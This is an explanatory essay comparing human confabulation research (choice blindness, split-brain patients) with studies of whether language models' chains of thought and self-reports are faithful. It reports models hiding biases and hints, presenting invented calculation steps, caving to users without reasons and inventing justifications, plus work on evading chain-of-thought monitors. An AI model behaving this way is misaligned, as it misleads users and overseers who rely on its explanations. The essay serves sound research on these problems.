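The effects seem to be real. A third of the 95% confidence intervals include zero, but the method used to calculate them treats the two versions of each file as unrelated samples, which makes the intervals wider than necessary. When the researchers ran the loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B, they found a gender bias every time and a bias towards ethnic minorities twice, and no bias changed direction.

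### Who decides what counts as a mention?

Researchers can't read tens of thousands of explanations by hand, so they have a language model decide whether each one acknowledges the influence. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much the choice of judge matters by applying different judges to the same 10,276 hint cases. One method searched for keywords and passed the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The other asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The table shows how often each method found an acknowledgement.

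| Hint | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they had not presented the professor's opinion as a reason. By its count, the models disclosed social pressure less often than rule-breaking, whereas by the other judge's count they acknowledged the professor's opinion more often than any other hint. The choice of judge also changes how the 12 models rank. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B comes first with one judge and seventh with the other.

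A judge can often agree with human readers and still be bad at detecting when an explanation mentions a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a judge that agreed with their own readings 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Agreement was high because most of the explanations did not mention the hint, so a judge that always answered "no" would also have scored well.

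Arcuschin and colleagues have better evidence that their judge is accurate. It matched the consensus of two human readers on 84% of 100 samples, and the readers sometimes disagreed with each other. Its mistakes were more often false mentions than missed ones, so they probably caused the study to miss some real biases rather than report false ones. Among features that flipped any decisions, only about 8% had a citation rate between 20% and 40%, so a threshold somewhat above or below 30% would change few of the results.

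### Is an incomplete explanation a false one?

Even a perfect judge could only establish that a model's explanation left something out. Zaman and Srivastava argue that an omission makes the explanation incomplete, not unfaithful. A model's answer depends on an enormous number of calculations, and any readable explanation has to omit most of them. The reasoning it includes might still be what led the model to its answer.

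To test this, they separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from the effect it has by changing the reasoning. Let *x* be the plain question and *c* the reasoning the model writes for it. Let *x*ₕ be the question with the hint and *c*ₕ the reasoning written for that version, and keep only cases where *c*ₕ never mentions the hint. If *p* is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

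direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

The second line removes the hint but keeps the reasoning that it influenced. If that reasoning did not affect the answer, the indirect effect would be zero. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models tested, on all three sets of questions. Later tests on two larger models gave similar results in several settings.

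So a chain of thought can help to produce an answer without naming the hint that shaped it. This is a good argument against the view that models always decide first and invent their reasons afterwards, but a weaker defence of the explanations they give. Claude Sonnet 4's argument about debt may really have led it to reject the loan, but if religion determined how harshly it judged the debt, the applicant still hasn't learned why she was turned down. Newell and Shanks's defence of the stocking shoppers has the same weakness.

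Zaman and Srivastava also found that models are more likely to mention a hint at least once if they get more attempts. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Google's small Gemma 3 4B model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 explanations. They take this as a sign that the model leaves the hint out for lack of space. But if each explanation had just a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention 89% of the time, and a user normally reads only one explanation. Extra attempts made little difference to the small models when the hints were in the metadata or were visual markers.

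Barez and colleagues agree that an explanation need not describe every calculation, but they require it to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how those factors led to the answer. By this standard, leaving out a hint that changed the answer is a serious failure. The two sides mostly accept the same experiments but disagree about how much an explanation must include.

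Some explanations fail by either standard. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation arriving at 4. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. The explanation left out the hint and presented invented steps as a calculation.

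This matters because many people treat chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers that involved chain of thought, and estimated that 21.7% relied on it to show how a model had reached its answer. 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI did so.

A chain of thought can also be logically coherent and still untrustworthy. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions about men and women with too little information to answer, so the correct response was always some version of "cannot be determined". The models' reasoning was logically coherent about as often when they gave a biased answer as when they gave the correct one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made some models less biased and others more biased, which suggests that the reduction in bias Karvonen and Marks saw in hiring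 doesn't hold everywhere.

### When the model needs its reasoning

Most of these experiments use tasks that a model could probably do without writing anything down. It can pick an option or approve a loan straight away, so its decision need not depend on the reasons it writes. Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish this kind of reasoning, which may only rationalise an answer, from reasoning that the model needs to find one. Their main result is the title of their paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. This is a good reason to trust the reasoning behind a long calculation more than the reasoning behind a loan decision.

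But training a model to reason does not seem to make it more likely to mention ordinary biases. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same base model but not the same reasoning training. On loans, the two models cited 97.0% and 97.2% of the features that influenced them, and each had three hidden biases. The large advantage that Chua and Evans found for reasoning models may therefore be limited to conspicuous hints. A professor's opinion is a separate piece of evidence that a model can consider, while an applicant's ethnicity may only change how believable the same income looks.

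Even in mathematics, a model's written steps do not always produce its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, and a few lines later uses 13 without comment. Following the written steps would give the wrong perimeter, so the model must have found the correct length in a way it did not write down.

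## Do people and models notice when their choice is swapped?

The experiments described so far show errors in a group's explanations, but they can rarely show that a particular person's explanation is false. A shopper who praised the quality of her stockings might have chosen the same pair wherever it was placed. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University in Sweden found a way to detect false explanations in individuals. They let someone choose between two things, secretly hand over the rejected one, and ask for the reasons behind the choice. Johansson presents this as continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, which psychologists often cited but had not turned into a research programme. A swap tests whether people know what they chose, but people who know this can still be wrong about what caused their choice.

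### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Participants knew that they would sometimes have to give reasons. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick:

1. The experimenter held up two photographs, with a copy of the opposite face hidden behind them.
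2. The participant pointed to the face they preferred.
3. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with a sleeve.
4. About two seconds later, the participant picked up the card, which showed the face they had rejected, and explained why they had chosen it.

The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked. The others objected, or showed some other sign of noticing, on 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Counting swaps that people identified only afterwards, the total was at most 26%. People with unlimited time to choose did somewhat better, but even when the faces were also fairly dissimilar, they noticed no more than 27% of swaps at the time. Overall, the similarity of the faces made no difference to how often people noticed.

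Inattention to the pictures doesn't seem to explain why people miss swaps. In an earlier version on a computer, an eye tracker confirmed that people looked at the faces before and after choosing, but they caught only 37% of the swaps. Most people also overestimate how well they would notice a swap. When the experimenters described a study with secret swaps to participants who had not noticed any, 84% believed they would have spotted such a change.

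Raters who did not know which faces had been swapped found the reasons for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for real choices, and participants were no more likely to have nothing to say. Some reasons applied only to the face in the participant's hand. For example, someone who chose a blonde woman but was handed a picture of a dark-haired one might say they chose her for her dark hair, which can't have been the reason. Other reasons applied only to the original face, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman praised her smile, so some trace of the real choice remained. Many reasons, such as "She has a nice face", were too general to assign to either face.

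The reasons people give for choices they made look just like the reasons they give for choices they never made. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is therefore the norm, but the similarity isn't enough to show this. Someone looking at a face can usually find something to like about it, whether or not they chose it. The reasons were also very short, averaging under 40 characters, so differences would be hard to detect.

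The researchers also say that most participants would have caught the swaps immediately if told to look for them. So the 13% figure measures how often people object when they have no reason to be suspicious, rather than how well they can remember a choice.

### From faces to opinions

People also miss swaps when they choose by taste or smell. In a supermarket experiment described in the dissertation *Choice Blindness* (2006), shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then sampled it again after the researchers secretly switched the contents of the containers. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

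Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a trick paper questionnaire to reverse two of each person's answers about moral principles and current controversies. Most participants (69%) missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had stated moments earlier.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such reversals last. In the first experiment, 140 people marked on a tablet how strongly they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as returning control of Swedish schools from local councils to the state. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, but the software had moved two of those answers to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only read out each proposal and their supposed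 position, while the other half also explained their position. Anyone could press a button to change an answer.

Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers, and 50% in a second experiment with 232 people. They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later. The table shows how many of these new ratings were on the opposite side of the scale from the original answer.

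| Original answer | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The difference between accepted and corrected answers arises partly because people had been less confident about the answers they accepted. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, since the software chose at random which to alter. In that comparison, the alterations shifted opinions by 12 to 13 points on a 100-point scale after a few minutes, and by 5 to 7 points after a week.

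Strandberg and colleagues also conclude that making up reasons strengthens the new opinion. When people accepted an altered answer, their later rating moved about 30 points if they had explained the answer and about 20 if they had only read it out. A week later, the shifts were about 20 and 10 points.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the altered ones, by about ten percentage points in each experiment. The altered answers they accepted may therefore have been on questions where their opinions were especially weak, and so easier to shift. Across all altered answers, corrected or not, explaining added only about 3 points to the immediate shift, which was not distinguishable from chance in either experiment. Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who talked for longer did not shift more. There is good evidence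 that a false record can change opinions, but much less evidence that confabulated reasons add to the change.

Changed preferences do not always last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) examined the same kind of shift in preferences between faces. According to Strandberg and colleagues, the shift found in that study had disappeared a week later.

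When the shift lasts, it is hard to explain by politeness alone. Someone who defends a reversed opinion to humour the experimenter has little reason to repeat it on paper a week later, unless they want to seem consistent. People whose shift lasts may really have changed their minds, but their argument for the reversed opinion still doesn't explain their original answer.

### Noticing and saying nothing

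Most choice-blindness experiments count a swap as missed if the participant doesn't mention or correct it. Moore and Haggard (2006) pointed out that people might notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this in two experiments, reported in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025).

In the first, 41 people looked at pairs of colour photographs and chose the one they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. On 8 of 30 trials, the computer then swapped in the other photograph, showed it for five seconds and asked them to explain their choice. An eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

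Participants reported 56% of the swaps at once. Of the 138 swaps they did not report, they later picked out 115 (83%), while wrongly picking only about 3% of the pairs that had not been swapped. Their pupils widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, even when they did not report the swap.

Ten participants never mentioned a swap during the trials. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. Participants who reported only some swaps mostly said they had blamed a wrong key press or a computer error.

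If their own accounts are right, those eight participants were not confabulating. Someone who explains a "choice" they know they didn't make, because that seems to be the task, knows the explanation is false. Their words would look the same in a transcript as those of someone who had been fooled. This may be another reason Johansson and colleagues found so little difference between the two sets of explanations, since people who are playing along can describe an attractive face as fluently as anyone else.

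Picking out a swapped pair afterwards doesn't prove that someone noticed the swap when it happened. Once told about the swaps, a participant might remember explaining a picture of a harbour, see that they prefer the other picture in that pair, and infer that the two were swapped. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. But 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the changes before the researchers revealed them, so most must have noticed at least some swaps during the experiment.

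The pupil measurements alone can't settle whether people notice a swap, because a pupil can widen in response to something unexpected even when the person couldn't say what was wrong. Pärnamets and colleagues had already found the same widening on unreported swaps in 2023 and took it as a sign of mental effort without awareness.

### How many swaps do people really miss?

The second experiment by Grassi and colleagues was closer to the original. Twenty-three people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces, again on a computer. They reported 60% of the swaps at once, but later picked out only 20 (29%) of the 68 that they clearly had not reported.

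This lower figure partly reflects how hard it is to remember strangers' faces. Participants later picked out only 53% of the swaps they had reported out loud, so the memory test misses many swaps that people did notice. We can roughly correct for this. Let *n* be the share of unreported swaps that people noticed, *h* the share of noticed swaps that they later pick out, and *f* the share of unswapped pairs that they pick out by mistake. Then

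share of unreported swaps picked out = *n* × *h* + (1 − *n*) × *f*.

For faces, *h* was 0.53 and *f* was 0.09, so a result of 0.29 implies that people noticed a little under half of the swaps they did not report. For the colour photographs, the same calculation implies that they noticed nearly all of the unreported swaps. These estimates are too low if people remember a swap less well when they did not mention it aloud, and too high if they can work out afterwards which pairs were swapped.

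So people may have failed to notice about half of the unreported face swaps, or about a fifth of all face swaps. Grassi and colleagues go too far when they write that their results "suggest no failure of detection". The samples are also small. In the first experiment, for example, the pupil data for swaps that people neither reported nor picked out come from 16 trials.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to the card trick. A wrong picture on a screen could be an innocent mistake, such as a slip of the finger. Someone holding a card that they have just watched an experimenter slide towards them has better reason to doubt their own memory, which makes real confabulation more likely. Objecting would also more or less mean accusing the experimenter of cheating, which makes silence more likely. Grassi and colleagues also used eight swaps instead of three, and people reported more of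 them as the experiment went on. Only 10 of the 41 participants reported the first swap of a colour photograph, although 31 picked it out afterwards.

Researchers disagree about whether people catch more swaps when the choice matters to them. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of swaps. They also cite *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* as evidence that people catch more swaps on issues they feel strongly about. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports no such effect, and the chance of winning a €50 coupon made no clear difference in Grassi and colleagues' first experiment. Confidence in the particular choice predicts detection more consistently. It was associated with more reporting in both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments and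 with more corrections in both of Strandberg and colleagues', whereas political involvement did not predict corrections.

### What happens to the original choice?

One explanation for choice blindness is that the false outcome overwrites the memory of the real choice. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, tested this with 88 people who rated how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a scale from 1 to 10. The computer later showed the ratings again and asked participants to explain half of them, including three it had changed by three points. Participants objected to 41% of the changes. The researchers then told them that some ratings had been false and asked them to recall the originals.

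People who had missed a change recalled their exact rating 43% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had caught it, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave the altered rating as their own in only about 3% of cases, counting both caught and missed changes. The changes did have a small effect on recall, which was off by an average of about half a point for altered ratings and about a quarter of a point for unaltered ones.

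People can therefore defend a false choice even if they remember the original. They may not think to compare the two, or they may have noticed the change and said nothing. Some may also have rated the face again and arrived at a similar number, which would look like good memory.

Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider's *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) removed much of the social pressure by warning participants that they might be shown the wrong choice. Thirty people looked at overlaid images of a face and a spiral and chose which to concentrate on. A computer guessed their choice from their brains' electrical activity, then showed them a picture of what they had supposedly chosen. On a quarter of trials, it showed the opposite of its guess. Participants then said which they had chosen and how confident they were.

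People's reports agreed with the computer's guess 71% of the time when the picture matched the guess, and 57% of the time when the picture contradicted it. Since the pictures contradicted the guess on randomly chosen trials, they must have influenced what people said, despite the warning. Politeness is an unlikely explanation here. The pictures had more influence when the brain signals favouring one item were weak or variable, which fits the finding that people defend their choices less often when they are unsure of them.

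Rebouillat and colleagues also report that people were more confident when they accepted false feedback than when they resisted it. This result is less secure because the computer sometimes guessed people's choices wrong, so the "false" picture it showed was sometimes true. In training trials, where the researchers told participants what to concentrate on, it guessed correctly 78% of the time. If it did equally well in the main experiment, about 22 in every 100 "false" pictures showed the person's real choice. People sided with the picture in 43 of every 100 false-feedback trials, so up to half of these apparent confabulations may have been correct and justifiably confident reports. The researchers found no sign in the practice trials that wrong guesses explained the effect of signal strength, but they couldn't determine from this which reports were false.

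People can also make the opposite mistake. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected a face they had wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action. This suggests that people check what they did, such as where they pointed, as well as what they preferred. That may be one reason the card trick works so well, since the card seems to come from where the participant pointed.

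### Chatbot replies as the test material

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether the people and language models that judge chatbot replies for developers would correct a false record of their preferences. Wu tested both on the same kind of material.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After four of the choices, they saw the rejected reply on the next page, labeled as their selection, and were asked to justify choosing it. They could no longer see the two replies side by side. They reported 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none.

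In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". A participant chose the reply that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this reply for its "specific and accurate information".

The table compares this result with those of the earlier experiments.

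| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Changes reported or corrected at once |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | Chatbot replies | 9% |
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces, with a card trick | 13% |
| Sagana and colleagues | Ratings of faces | 41% |
| Strandberg and colleagues | Political answers | 48% and 50% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Colour photographs | 56% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Faces, on a computer | 60% |

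The rate depends on the task. Wu's participants probably had weak preferences, because they agreed with the judgments already recorded for these replies only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were also paid online workers with no experimenter to talk to, so they may have seen little point in interrupting the task to complain.

Participants did notice some of the 91% of swaps that they failed to report. Two in five showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Nine people who had never objected later described what had happened. Some of the written justifications also matched the reply the person had originally chosen, not the one on the page. The difference between missing a swap and not reporting it matters for whether people know what they chose, but Wu argues that it makes no difference to a company collecting judgments,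 since the company gets the same data either way.

### The model can look back

Wu gave 200 pairs of replies to 15 models from eight developers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose a reply and explained why. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had preferred the *other* reply and asked what made that one stronger. Here, a model counts as noticing the false statement if its answer corrects it.

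Nine of the models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When a model accepted it, the result could look very much like human choice blindness. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 had preferred Response B and called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When it was told that it had preferred A, it praised A as "focused, clear, and relevant" and criticised B for introducing a confusing tangent. This happened in only one of 100 pilot trials.

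The model's first answer was still in the conversation, so it could correct the false statement just by comparing it with the earlier text, whereas Wu's human participants had to rely on memory. These figures therefore don't show that most models know their own choices better than people do.

The deception also differed, because the people saw an altered page with nothing else on the screen to contradict it, while the models saw a false claim about a record that was still intact. In an equivalent test of a person, a researcher would leave the person's own note on the desk, saying that they chose B because A was repetitive, and then remark that they had chosen A. We would expect nearly everyone to object, but anyone else who read the note could make the same correction. By the observer test, then, the models' corrections are not evidence of privileged access.

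Wu also ran a version in which the model's first answer was only a letter, without reasons. Acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four of the 15 models and fell in one, while six still corrected nearly every false statement. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Wu's abstract describes blindness as surging to over 50%, but a rise that large was not typical.

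Wu takes the increase as evidence that some models only match the false statement against the wording of their earlier reasons. That may be right, but the letter was still in the conversation, so DeepSeek-R1 could still have corrected the mistake. A paragraph of reasons may make the conflict harder to overlook. Or the model may be going along with the user, which is easier when it has only a single letter to contradict. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, but a follow-up could, by asking the model which reply it had chosen before asking it to defend the other one. If it named the right letter and then defended the wrong reply, it would be going along with the user.

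Deleting the model's first answer would not make the test equivalent to the human one, because the model would have no record of its choice and could only evaluate the pair again. Sagana and colleagues found that people whose choice has been swapped usually remember something about it.

### Going along with the user

In another condition, Wu tested compliance directly. The user correctly stated which reply the model had chosen, then said, without giving any argument, that the other one was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models for which Wu ran this condition correctly, the median model switched 91.4% of the time.

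This figure measures something different from the similar 91% of swaps that people failed to report, because there was no false record to notice here. It shows that models can give up a choice even when the user has just stated it correctly. Most of the models that reliably corrected a calm false statement gave in when the user disagreed. A tendency to favour their own earlier answers might partly explain the corrections, but it was evidently too weak to withstand an objection.

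Another person's opinion may reasonably decide between two replies that are almost equally good, and many of the pairs were probably close. But a model that switches nine times out of ten without hearing a reason is also switching when the replies aren't close. We don't know how people would compare, because Wu did not put the human participants under the same pressure.

The models in this condition behaved somewhat like Grassi and colleagues' silent participants, who assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment and did what the task seemed to require. A model trained to be helpful may likewise produce whatever argument the user seems to want. In both cases, someone who saw only the final explanation could mistake compliance for ignorance of the original choice.

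Researchers can partly distinguish people who missed the swap from people who noticed it but went along by asking them afterwards what they noticed, as Grassi and colleagues did. The same follow-up is less informative with a model. The model may reply correctly just by rereading its first answer, if that is still in the conversation, and it may reply incorrectly because it is still complying with a user who has just pushed for a different answer.

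## What do split-brain patients show, and what is the nearest experiment on a model?

Researchers who study split-brain patients often know the true cause of a patient's action, because they chose it and showed it only to the half of the brain that usually can't speak. By swapping a photograph, researchers can expose a false explanation but can't find the true one, because nobody knows why the person preferred the original face.

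### The claw, the snow and the shovel

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two hemispheres of the brain. Surgeons have cut it in a small number of people with epilepsy that other treatments could not control.

When someone looks at the centre of a screen, a picture flashed on one side goes to the hemisphere on the opposite side. In an intact brain, the corpus callosum carries visual information between the hemispheres. After surgeons cut it, each hemisphere has only its own picture, at least in the classic account. Each hemisphere also controls the fingers of the opposite hand, and usually only the left hemisphere can speak.

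Michael Gazzaniga, who helped start this research, describes its most famous trial in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). He and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken's claw and the right hemisphere a snow scene. The patient then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with the right hand to match the claw and a shovel with the left hand to match the snow. When the researchers asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel, the patient said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

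The speaking hemisphere had seen the claw and could see what both hands were pointing at, but had not seen the snow. A bystander with the same information might well have given the same explanation, so the answer is not evidence of privileged access under the observer test.

*A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today* describes a split-brain patient whose right hemisphere could read. When experimenters flashed the command "stand up" to that hemisphere, he stood up. When they asked why, he replied, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

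### Does everyone have an interpreter?

Gazzaniga and LeDoux called the system behind these answers the interpreter. Gazzaniga believes it operates in everyone and is "always hard at work, seeking the meaning of events". On this view, our ordinary sense of why we act also comes from the interpreter.

Some of his evidence comes from people with intact brains. In one experiment, a light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom 20% of the time, in random order. Always guessing "top" would be right 80% of the time. Most people look for a pattern instead, and are right only 68% of the time. Guessing "top" on a random 80% of trials would give the same expected score, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In split-brain patients, the right hemisphere settles on "top", as rats do, while the left keeps looking for a pattern and always has a theory about it.

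This is evidence that the left hemisphere tends to look for order where there is none. It is weaker evidence of how people explain their own actions, because the participants are looking for a pattern on the screen.

Generalising from split-brain patients is also hard because their brains lack a connection that most people have. A person with an intact brain who chose a shovel because of a snow scene would presumably say so. The patients show what can happen when the speaking system has no information about the cause of a choice, but not how often this happens in everyone else. We need experiments on ordinary people, such as Nisbett and Wilson's, to find that out.

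Only about a dozen split-brain patients have been studied intensively, according to Discover's *the last of the split brain patients*. Surgeons cut all the main connections between the hemispheres in some patients and only the corpus callosum in others. Gazzaniga concedes in Scientific American that the first three cases were unusual, because most people's right hemispheres can't handle even rudimentary language. Most patients' right hemispheres therefore wouldn't have understood the command "stand up". Another patient, J.W., began to speak from the right hemisphere 13 years after surgery.

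The best-known explanations are also anecdotes, so we can't use them to estimate how often patients confabulate. Gazzaniga's article doesn't report how often patients invented a reason and how often they said they didn't know. A vivid answer such as the chicken shed is more likely to be retold than "I don't know."

### How divided are these patients?

de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, brought together researchers who disagree about what the operation does. They accept that it largely divides perception. Most patients can't say whether a shape on the left matches one on the right, for example. But patients can accurately report that something has appeared anywhere in the visual field, and where, using either hand or speech. When earlier patients said they had seen "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't identify or name it.

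A split-brain patient's hand does not always respond best to what its own hemisphere sees. One patient matched pictures better when they appeared on the left, even when he answered aloud or with his right hand. Under the classic account, his left hand should have done better with those pictures than his right hand or his voice.

There are several possible explanations. Other nerve pathways survive the operation, and each hemisphere has some control over both arms. The hemispheres may also learn to signal to each other through small movements of the eyes or face. In one experiment, a patient couldn't name a digit flashed on the left, so he guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down until he reached the right number. One hemisphere seems to have been helping the other, but de Haan and colleagues point out that he may have known the digit all along and had trouble saying it.

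One of Gazzaniga's favourite examples also shows how hard it is to know what each hemisphere contributed. According to Discover, he flashed "smile" to a patient's right hemisphere and "face" to the left, and the patient's right hand drew a smiling face. The left hemisphere normally controls that hand, but it had seen only "face". Either some information about the smile crossed over, or the hemispheres took turns drawing. Gazzaniga had seen them take turns with the words "bow" and "arrow". The patient drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words, but when given "sky" and "scraper" he drew a sky and a scraper instead of a tall building.

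de Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't yet settle whether these patients have one consciousness or two. Some later writers still defend a version of the divided view, including *Hemispheric disparity theory*, which argues that the patients' unity is only apparent.

Whatever the answer, the case for confabulation requires only that the speaking system had no information about the snow when the patient explained choosing the shovel. Partial transfer makes that less certain than the classic account suggests, but a patient who knew about the snow would have had little reason to mention chickens. The trial remains good evidence that someone can fluently explain an action without knowing its cause.

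### A word the model did not choose

Researchers can also give a language model something to explain whose cause it has no direct record of. They do this with a prefilled reply, which is text they place in the model's turn as if the model had generated it. In Wu's experiment, the user misdescribed a correct record, but a prefilled reply makes the record itself false, so the model can't find the truth just by rereading it.

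In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested several of Anthropic's Claude models. He showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The usual answer was that it was an accident.

A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely response, as any reader could. Or it could check the word against what it had computed before the reply, including any prediction of what it was about to say. To distinguish between these, Lindsey used concept injection, which changed the earlier computation and left the text alone.

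1. A model processes text in a series of stages called layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, or *activations*, for every token. Lindsey recorded the activations at one layer just before the model answered the request "Tell me about bread".
2. He subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words. The remaining pattern, *v*, roughly represents the concept of bread.
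3. As the model read the sentence in the main experiment, he added this pattern to its activations *h*, giving *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the injection.
4. He then filled in "bread" as the reply and asked if the model had meant it.

With the injection, the model more often accepted the word as its own. It also made up a reason for producing it. In one of Lindsey's two examples, the model gave its reason confidently. In the other, it began to justify the word, then backed away from the justification as bizarre.

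Lindsey tested 50 random pairs of sentences and words and measured how often the model called the reply accidental. An injection might disrupt the model so much that it accepts any word, so he also injected concepts unrelated to the prefilled word. The matching concept reduced these denials more than the unrelated concepts did. He also tried injecting the matching concept only after the reply, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant the word. This had no similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the reply to reduce denials in this way.

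The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, both now superseded. He also reports smaller effects in many of the other models, but the evidence for those is weaker. With 50 trials, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. He also reported each model's largest effect across many layers and strengths, and some of those maximums would be above zero by chance. The result for Opus 4.1 is more secure because it appears across a range of neighbouring layers.

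The experiment also doesn't measure how often models confabulate. Lindsey counted denials, excluding answers that first accepted the word and then backtracked. He didn't count how many of the acceptances came with an invented reason.

### Did the model check its intentions?

Lindsey concludes that the model compares the word in its reply with its earlier "intentions", meaning the stored results of its earlier computation. The controls support part of this conclusion, because the text was the same with and without the injection. Someone who read only the transcript would have had to give the same answer both times. The model's answers changed because they depended on internal states that the reader could not see, so it had privileged access in that limited sense.

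It is less clear whether those states are intentions. Lindsey added the pattern while the model was reading the sentence, so the injection may have made the sentence itself seem related to bread. The model could then judge that "bread" was a natural response without checking any plan to say it. Lindsey found that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, which rules out that the injection overwrote the text, but the model may still have associated the sentence with bread.

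On either reading, the model's conclusion was false but based on something real. A person might make the same mistake if they checked their diary to see whether they had agreed to a meeting, and a colleague had secretly added the entry. Checking the diary is sensible and usually gives the right answer. But if the person went on to explain why they had wanted to go to the meeting, that explanation would be confabulation.

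### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Lindsey also asked models directly whether they could detect an injected thought and name it. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. Lindsey warns that even in successful trials, vivid details, such as a thought that feels "overly intense", may be invented.

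Detecting an injection and naming its content may be separate abilities. When Lindsey injected random patterns that represented no known concept, the model reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named followed no obvious pattern. He suspects the model made the words up, though it may still have detected a change.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested this with 821 concepts on two large open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Both models detected an injection far more often than they named the injected concept. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the layers tested, counting only coherent answers.

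| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injected thought | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

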